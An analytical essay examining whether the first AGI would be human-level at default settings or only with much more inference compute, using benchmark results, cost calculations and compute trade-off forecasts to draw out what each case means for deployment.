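# Whether the First AGI Would Be Human-Level Out of the Box or Only With Extra Inference Compute, and What Follows for Deployment

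## The two cases and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task a human professional can. Developers could reach it by building a model good enough to do such work on an ordinary request, or by letting a weaker model use far more computation on each task, with software around it to organise the work. Which comes first affects how many copies could run at the start, what their work would cost, who gets access, and how much testers and regulators can find out beforehand.

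Suppose a hospital wants to know whether to replace an ageing scanner, and an analyst would need a working day to read the files, do the sums and write a recommendation. One imaginary AI system takes the files and a one-line request, works for a few minutes and returns a report as good as the analyst's. A second system, given the same request, returns a confused report. It matches the first system's report only when engineers let it write dozens of drafts, look up prices, run its sums in a spreadsheet and pass each draft to further copies of itself for checking. It then produces a thousand times as much text as the first system, and people will read almost none of it.

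Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. Suppose the analyst uses 50,000 tokens of thought and writing in the day. If the quick system also uses 50,000, each of its tokens does as much as one human token, so its *capabilities per token* are 1. The laborious system uses 50 million, so its capabilities per token are 0.001. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million tokens. At that price, counting only output, the quick system's report costs $2.50 and the laborious system's costs $2,500. If the analyst earns $500 a day, the *cost ratio* (the cost of the AI's computation divided by what a human would earn for the same task) is 0.005 for the quick system and 5 for the laborious one.

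A *human equivalent* is enough running AI to do the work of one human professional. A data centre that could run a million human equivalents of the quick system could run only a thousand of the laborious one.

The two systems are the ends of a scale. A real system might need three times the analyst's tokens or fifty times, and the multiple might change from one report to the next.

### Making a model and running it

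Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the life of a model into pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and the model learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computation used to produce a model is its *training compute*, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

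Post-training refines the result. Developers may show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, they can base the reward on whether the answer is correct. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. They can also use it for *distillation*, which means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower process produced using more computation.

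Deployment means putting the model to use, either inside the company or with customers. Most leading developers sell access to their models but keep the parameters, the numbers a model learned in training, private. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

Running a trained model on a task is inference, and the computation this takes is *inference compute*. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so that

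inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, took about 350 billion operations per token by this estimate. Some later models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. A developer can therefore use more computation on a task by choosing a bigger model or generating more tokens. The laborious system at the hospital uses more tokens.

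Inference also happens during training. Ord distinguishes the inference that serves a customer's request from the inference a developer uses to generate training data by having a model work at length on tasks.

A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. It can be as simple as a calculator, which is Bengio and colleagues' example, or as elaborate as the hospital's drafting and checking system. Scaffolds often, but not always, multiply the number of tokens a task takes.

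### Three readings of "out of the box"

The phrase "out of the box" is vaguer than it sounds, and on some tasks the vagueness decides the answer.

On the strictest reading, "out of the box" means an *immediate answer*: the model writes no reasoning before it replies, like a person answering on the spot without a notepad. Customers can no longer test some of the strongest models this way. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists no "none" setting for reasoning on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol and recommends "low" instead, although other models in the family still have "none". Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, *Effort*, says that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A request to switch it off on Opus 5.5 returns an error.

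A more natural reading is *built-in reasoning at ordinary settings*. The customer changes no settings, and the model reasons for as long as it does by default. The developer chooses that default, which can vary between models. Anthropic has five effort levels, from "low" to "max", and sets the default at "high" for Fable 5.2 but "medium" for Opus 5.5. Earlier Opus models defaulted to "high", so customers who relied on the default dropped a level when they moved to Opus 5.5. An effort level also doesn't fix the number of tokens the model uses. At low effort, the model still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

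Published scores often come from a setting other than the default. GPT-6 Astra's default effort is medium, but Artificial Analysis ran it at maximum effort to get the score of 57 reported on its Intelligence Index. Those runs averaged 19.2 minutes and $6.24 per task, so the score doesn't measure what the model does out of the box.

On the loosest reading, the box is *a released product with its own tools*. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Suppliers increasingly sell the parts of a scaffold together with the model. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers computer use and the coordination of several agents as ready-made features. Taken far enough, this reading erases the distinction between the two cases. If the maker of the laborious system sold its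 apparatus as one product and hid the drafts, the hospital would pay a very high price but would see a system that did the job out of the box.

From here on, "out of the box" means a model using its built-in reasoning at ordinary settings, with no added scaffold or enlarged inference budget, unless stated otherwise. Customers get this setup by default, and the definition separates the model's own ability from what the surrounding software adds.

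### How the answer changes with the reading

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of games that people can solve. The trade publication R&D World reported that every frontier system in the first round of tests at launch scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses, which are the scaffolds testers use. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other is an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

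| Effort setting | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium (default) | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At the default setting in the standard harness, Astra is far from mastering these games. With the adapter, it is arguably better than people. R&D World reports that in the run at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed. Whether the model is human-level at these games out of the box depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the model. There is a decent case that it does, because OpenAI lists both preserved reasoning and the condensing of conversations among the features open to any developer, so the standard harness arguably removes something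 the model normally has. ARC Prize treats the adapter as a separate harness, which is also defensible.

ARC Prize also lists a row with effort at "none", where Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness. This row may just come from a run in which nobody set an effort level, because OpenAI offers no "none" setting on Astra and the score is very close to the one at medium. The score is therefore not reliable evidence of how well Astra does with an immediate answer.

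The adapter runs performed better and also cost less at every level, so in this case good software saved computation. A scaffold and a large inference budget often come together, but a system can need one without the other.

*Elicitation* means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing. A *capability overhang* is ability within a model's reach that nobody has yet elicited. A tester who had used only the standard harness would have left a large overhang on these games.

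The product reading does not always make such a difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Sceptics suspected that METR's plain scaffolds led it to underestimate the models, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two kinds of scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and neither product outperformed METR's defaults. This result is reassuring about METR's numbers, but it is weaker evidence about models working alone, because the study compared one scaffold with another and both models have since had several successors.

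### Human-level at what?

The term "human-level" is hard to apply to a system whose abilities are uneven, because such a system has no single level to compare with a person's. In 2025 AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the standard of a gold medallist. Yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. They call such uneven abilities "jagged". A jagged system's capabilities per token may be well above 1 in one field and far below it in another, so an average would not describe its ability in either.

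Ord grants that this complicates the idea, and suggests asking, for one job at a time, whether the first systems that can do it better than humans will cost more or less than human wages. The hospital can answer this for its report by finding out whether it costs $2.50 or $2,500, without settling what intelligence is. A system might translate contracts out of the box at a hundredth of a translator's fee, but manage a long engineering project only with a heavy scaffold, at ten times an engineer's fee.

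These answers are clear, but together they do not give a date for AGI. If the definition requires a system to do virtually every cognitive task, the hardest tasks determine whether it qualifies. The first system to qualify could do most jobs out of the box and still need a great deal of extra inference compute for the last few.

### Where the question came from

Before anyone put the question in terms of inference compute, researchers argued about whether language models would lead to AGI at all. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked for their best guess at what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected roughly a scaled-up language model with tweaks to its design and training, plus scaffolding to help it make plans and carry them out. Two of those seven thought the possibility deserved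 attention however likely it was, because researchers can already study language models but not their unknown successors.

Four interviewees leaned the other way. Adam Gleave pointed out that training data might run out first. Daniel Filan recalled that people once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because that was the exciting breakthrough at the time. The remaining six can't be counted on either side, because not every topic came up in every interview. McLean also warns that the sample may not represent the field.

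The interviews bear on this question only indirectly. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks "more cheaply than a human". That definition excludes an expensive first AGI, so the laborious system at the hospital fails it however good its reports are. Ryan Greenblatt came closest to describing an expensive first AGI. He thought systems much dumber than humans in some respects might still automate a massive share of work, in very different ways from humans.

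In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose mathematics scores rose with the computation it used on each problem. Two months later, an essay written for an AI safety course and posted online put the question in its present words. The essay estimated how many AGIs could run at first, with most estimates between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human equivalents. At one extreme, GPT-4 might already be an AGI, given the right software and enough inference compute. At the other, an enormous training run might yield a model that answered virtually any question without needing to think. The essay said developers would probably combine larger training runs with more inference compute, and concluded that the first AGI was unlikely to be human-level "out of the box". It suggested that the first AGI might need anything from no extra tokens to 10,000 times as many as a person.

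"Out of the box" was meant to describe a chatbot that replied at once. The strongest models of 2026 no longer fit that description, because their developers made reasoning before they reply the default. It is still unclear whether the first AGI will need much more computation than the default provides.

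## How more computation at run time raises performance

Extra inference compute lets a model take more steps on a task and make more attempts at it. It doesn't add to what the model learned in training, because the model's parameters stay fixed while it works. How much the extra compute helps depends mostly on whether a person or program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Longer written reasoning

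The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to solve a problem with many dependent steps in a single token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and build on them, much as a person does long division on paper. The developer only raises the token limit for the same question, and still gets one answer.

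OpenAI's o1 made using more compute at inference to improve performance famous. Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute three- to tenfold, although the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up. The hospital's system could reason for a week about the price of a scanner without finding it. An early mistake can also make the later steps wrong, and a model can abandon a right answer as it keeps reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found models replacing a correct answer with a worse one on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria.

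### Many attempts and a checker

A developer can also run the same question many times and pick one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts will include a correct answer about 10% of the time, and 100 attempts will include one about 63% of the time.

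Somebody still has to find it. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones, which sounds strict. A thousand attempts would yield about 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and the checker would pass all 10 of the right ones along with about 50 of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the answers it accepts are right. Further attempts don't improve that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A better checker does:

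| Wrong answers the checker passes | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| none | 100% |

Mathematics and code gain most from extra computation mainly because programs can check the answers. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, and a good set of tests rejects most broken code. No comparable program can check a recommendation about a hospital scanner, so a person or another copy of the model has to judge it.

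Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer. On the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one, which is unlikely when p is 1%.

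McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a perfect checker improves performance. They let models submit up to 999 answers to a question, and in one version of the experiment told the model after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is overstated, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, without having to choose among them. Feedback made much less difference in software engineering, perhaps because a model that can run its own code already has a rough checker.

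The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A success rate of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts do no better than one. Real results fall somewhere between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, with every run succeeding or every run failing. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous.

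### Search, tools and memory

Separate attempts waste work because each one starts over. A search program keeps partial solutions, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the others. When the compute budget runs out, it returns the best complete solution it has reached. The number of branches makes search difficult. Ten options at each of eight steps give 100 million complete paths, so a search depends heavily on the scores it uses to prune them.

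ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tackled the benchmark by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples, without using a neural network. Their system solved only 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, but it was very cheap to run, at $0.000035 per task.

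A language model can propose much better candidates. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which several agents write and test programs separately, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its checker is still imperfect, because a program can reproduce every example and contain the wrong rule.

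Tools give a model information it couldn't produce by writing. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads. A calculator prevents multiplication errors, and a web browser can find the price of the scanner. Tool use fails when the tool returns something wrong or the model misreads the result. Each call also adds text to the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

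Long jobs therefore need some kind of memory. Under *compaction*, the model replaces the older part of its record with a summary. It can also keep notes in files, as Frieder's agents do when they record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts for the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from using compaction and keeping the model's earlier reasoning. But a summary can drop a detail that matters later, and the model may have no way of noticing the loss.

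### Teams of agents

A team consists of several copies of a model, or several different models, that divide a task or check each other's work. Usually one agent splits the job into parts and combines the results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, a system that holds one long conversation per game. It can ask a separate builder to write a working model of the game's rules, try to falsify that model, and then use it to plan. Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986.

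Teams help most when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. One agent at the hospital could read the maintenance records while another collected prices, but neither could write the recommendation until both had finished. Every handover uses tokens and can lose information. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so a second copy's approval is weaker evidence than a second analyst's would be.

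### Long tasks and the half-life model

On a long task, one mistake can ruin hours of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of this, based on METR's data. Measure a task by the time a human would need for it, and suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. The agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

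P = 2^(−t/h).

Under this model, an agent with a half-life of two hours completes a two-hour task half the time, a four-hour task one time in four and an eight-hour task one time in sixteen. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. The agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long, or less than two minutes.

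Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, any one of which can fail the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. If he is right, checks between subtasks should help a great deal.

Suppose the agent with the two-hour half-life finds out only at the end of the eight-hour task whether it has succeeded. It needs 16 attempts on average, or 128 hours of work. Now cut the task into four two-hour stages, put a check that never errs after each one, and let the agent redo any stage it fails. Each stage takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes 16 hours of work. With a check every hour, it takes about 11. If s is the length of work between checks, the expected total is

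t × 2^(s/h).

The total computation needed grows exponentially with the distance between checks but only in proportion to the length of the task. An agent with frequent, reliable checks could therefore do very long tasks with a tolerable amount of computation.

The checks needn't be perfect either. If the checker that passes 5% of wrong results inspects only the finished eight-hour task, 57% of the results it accepts are right. If it inspects each two-hour stage, 82% of the finished tasks are right. This requires dividing the work into stages whose results somebody can check, which isn't possible for some work.

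The constant failure rate itself has not held up well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put models' 80% time horizons at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, when the half-life model predicts about a third. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. What persuaded him was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

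P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

Setting k = 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the agent with a two-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task about one time in five instead of one in sixteen. On tasks shorter than two hours, it does worse than the half-life model predicts.

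*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which a task's length works like an opponent's rating in chess. The standard Bradley–Terry formula gives the agent a 2/(2 + 8) chance of success on the eight-hour task, which is also one in five. Which explanation is right affects how much it helps to cut long tasks into stages. It helps less if long tasks are hard because they contain harder parts than if they merely give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

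Zhao argues that curves like these can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. Average success is then 45% on two-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Success falls much more gently than it would with a single half-life, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

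Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment attributed most of this drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao restarted the model at step 25 with the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. The task is artificial and Zhao tested only two models, but the result favours working in stages, because restarting from a verified result seems to help with clutter in the prompt as well as with accumulated errors.

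### Measured curves

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of a grid-puzzle benchmark, with six attempts per task. With 1,024 attempts per task, which took 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. The gain was about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation.

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have since produced more careful curves. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same plain scaffold and much larger budgets than usual. The gains below are averages across the six models. The last column gives a rough gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

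| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
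| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the benchmark's usual budget is already close to the largest one tested. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens, while on HealthBench every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

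Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while reductions in token use were less uniform.

The effect is large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports 80% time horizons (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) at two token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated both the models' capability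 and how quickly it was improving.

AISI's explanation is that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview and the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 both levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 could get no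 further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

In the ARC Prize results of 4 December 2026, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider's adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry, for instance, had four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Because entrants can't raise their scores by adding hardware, most of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 presumably came from better models and methods rather than more computation at run time.

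### What a logarithmic cost axis hides

Charts of score against computation usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. These results form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which looks like steady progress, but on an ordinary axis they rise steeply and then almost flatten.

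Suppose a system scores 40% at $1 per task and gains ten points with each tenfold increase in cost. It then scores 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. Going from 40% to 50% costs an extra $9 and going from 60% to 70% costs an extra $900, but the two steps look identical on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis. Many curves flatten even on a logarithmic axis. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as typical when a model gets more reasoning time.

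In AISI's tests, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Even the last few points of improvement were cheap compared with a security expert's pay.

A rising curve also doesn't show whether one long attempt was the best use of the tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also be enough for 25 short attempts, and if these were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But if the short attempts succeed only on the easiest 5% of tasks, repeating them gains nothing and the long attempt is much better. There is some evidence for this in AISI's set of hard cyber tasks, about 8% of which models solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues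 found that splitting a budget between attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model keeps working in one computer environment.

Irregular suggests measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As budgets grow, it falls at first because the agent has enough to finish, then rises as more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. A chart of scores alone doesn't show the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

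Running a model at higher effort does not always cost more. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort run was the cheapest of its runs in the standard harness and had the highest score. ARC Prize explains that the model solved games in fewer actions at that setting, so it needed fewer calls and fewer tokens overall.

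## Why the first AGI may need extra computation, and why it may not

Suppose developers can make AI more capable by using more compute for either training or inference, and training compute grows gradually. The most capable system at any moment would then be one of the best-trained models, running with as much inference compute as it can benefit from. As models improve, that system would reach human level while the same model at its ordinary settings still fell short. The first AGI would belong to whoever used the most inference compute per task, and everyone else would have to wait for a better-trained model that could do the same work with less.

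Demonstrating AGI with extra computation needn't take a huge budget, because one copy is enough. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run millions of copies of it. A developer with enough chips to run a million copies at ordinary settings could give one copy 10,000 times the usual computation using only 1% of those chips, provided the work can run in parallel.

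The argument depends on two uncertain assumptions, that training improves without large jumps and that extra inference compute still helps on the hardest tasks.

### From Davidson to Greenblatt

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) modelled the time between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in mathematics, where generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times bigger. A training run ten times too small for AGI might therefore be enough if the finished model got 100 times the thinking time. He guessed that extra thinking time could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Including this effect in his model brought full automation forward by about five years.

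Davidson expected developers to make the trade because they would have computation to spare. His best guesses were that training an AGI would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that running one would take 10^16 operations a second. Under these and some other assumptions, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first. Only tens of thousands of people were working on the software of the most advanced AI, so developers could match those people's output much earlier by running a weaker model with a lot of extra computation. In a footnote to the second part of his report, Davidson added that each AGI would take so much computation to run that at first "your AGI workforce will be smaller than your human one".

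This surplus will be large only if AGI takes a great deal of computation to train. If a much smaller training run is enough, AGI will arrive when the world has fewer chips, and developers will have less computation for each task. Davidson noted that if training took less than 10^28 operations, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much. But even a small surplus would probably be enough for a demonstration.

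In the main text of the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than a human as soon as it could do a task at all, because $10 an hour already bought as much computation as the human brain uses, by a standard estimate. He allowed only in a footnote that the first AI to manage a valuable task might be very expensive, with the price falling later. The footnote seems more plausible, because the brain estimate gives the price of running a mind as efficient as a human one, and the first AGI could be far less efficient.

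Ryan Greenblatt made the case more directly in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, after OpenAI's o3 appeared to show that inference could replace training on a large scale, though inefficiently. Earlier forecasters had assumed that a developer could run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents as soon as AI outperformed top experts. Greenblatt thought the number might start far lower, at perhaps 20,000 if each AI cost ten times as much as a person. He called the AIs "smarter" because, by the time expert-level work became cheap and plentiful, heavy spending would buy a small amount of work well above expert level.

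Greenblatt also noted that the expensive AGI might go largely unused. A company that can afford one expert-level attempt might get more value from a hundred cheaper attempts at easier tasks. In that case, the company would reach AGI-level performance mainly in tests and do its real work with the same model using less inference compute.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that shortly after AI can automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that the first AGI may need extra computation, because "shortly after" leaves room for a brief but expensive stage.

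### The exchange rate

Ord's figure, that ten times the inference compute is worth three to ten times the training compute, comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, 2023). The paper covers five techniques, including repeated attempts, written reasoning and search, and estimates how much training compute a developer could save without losing performance.

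| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with a chain of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Ord's range is the inverse of the estimate for most language tasks. If cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute, then a tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as increasing training compute by a factor of about 3 (√10) to 10.

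Villalobos and Atkinson had seen enormous savings only in coding problems and formal proofs, where answers are easy to check, and they didn't expect many economically important tasks to be like that. Because the techniques overlap, they thought combining them would reduce training compute by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even a factor of 100 was roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so on some tasks a developer could use GPT-4 with extra inference compute to imitate a model larger than any that existed at the time.

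Experiments with the board game Hex suggest that the rate at which search can replace training depends on how good the player already is. The players were AlphaZero-type agents, which search through possible moves before choosing one. Weak agents needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong agents needed only about 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, more training could no longer replace search, because larger networks couldn't reach that level without more search. If professional work is like Hex, extra inference compute helps most on the last stretch to human level. But that comparison is doubtful, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

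All of these estimates predate reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used newer benchmark results and found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, which is within the range of the older estimates. In the paper's example, which uses the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

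Oddly, those two token counts differ by a factor of 14, not 25. The difference in computation would be even smaller if the less-trained models were also smaller, because they would then do less work per token. So on this benchmark, inference may be a better substitute for training than the factor of 25 suggests. The comparison is rough, because each figure averages the ten best scores among models that also differ in age and design.

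### An illustration in years

The exchange rate makes it possible to estimate how much sooner the expensive AGI would arrive. Suppose ten times the inference compute is worth r times the training compute, training compute grows by a factor g each year, and a developer gives its model m times the usual inference. Then

years gained = log m × log r ÷ log g,

with logarithms to base 10. The table takes m = 100, which is purely an illustration, since nobody knows what multiple the first AGI will need.

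| Ten times the inference is worth | Training grows 3× a year | Training grows 5× a year | Training grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the training | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 times the training | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 times the training | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Epoch AI figures that Ord cites. At that pace, using 100 times as much inference compute would make AI reach human level 1.4 to 2.9 years sooner. Ruiloba Portilla's rate is close to the one in the middle row and gives about two years.

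Ord thinks growth in training compute has slowed since 2024, which would lengthen the lead gained by paying for extra inference. But better algorithms also make training compute more effective, and Davidson estimated in 2023 that they were doubling its effectiveness roughly every year. Fivefold annual growth in compute would then have the same effect as tenfold growth, shortening the lead to between one and two years.

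### Plateaus

Extra compute might level off below human level. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every period in the data, and performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work offered a theoretical model in which the trade works over a factor of about 1,000 at most. Davidson had thought the trade might in theory work almost indefinitely, although the experiments covered only a few factors of ten. If the reviewer is right and the best model is further than that from human level, no amount of extra compute will turn it into an AGI. This makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 was already an AGI that lacked only the right software.

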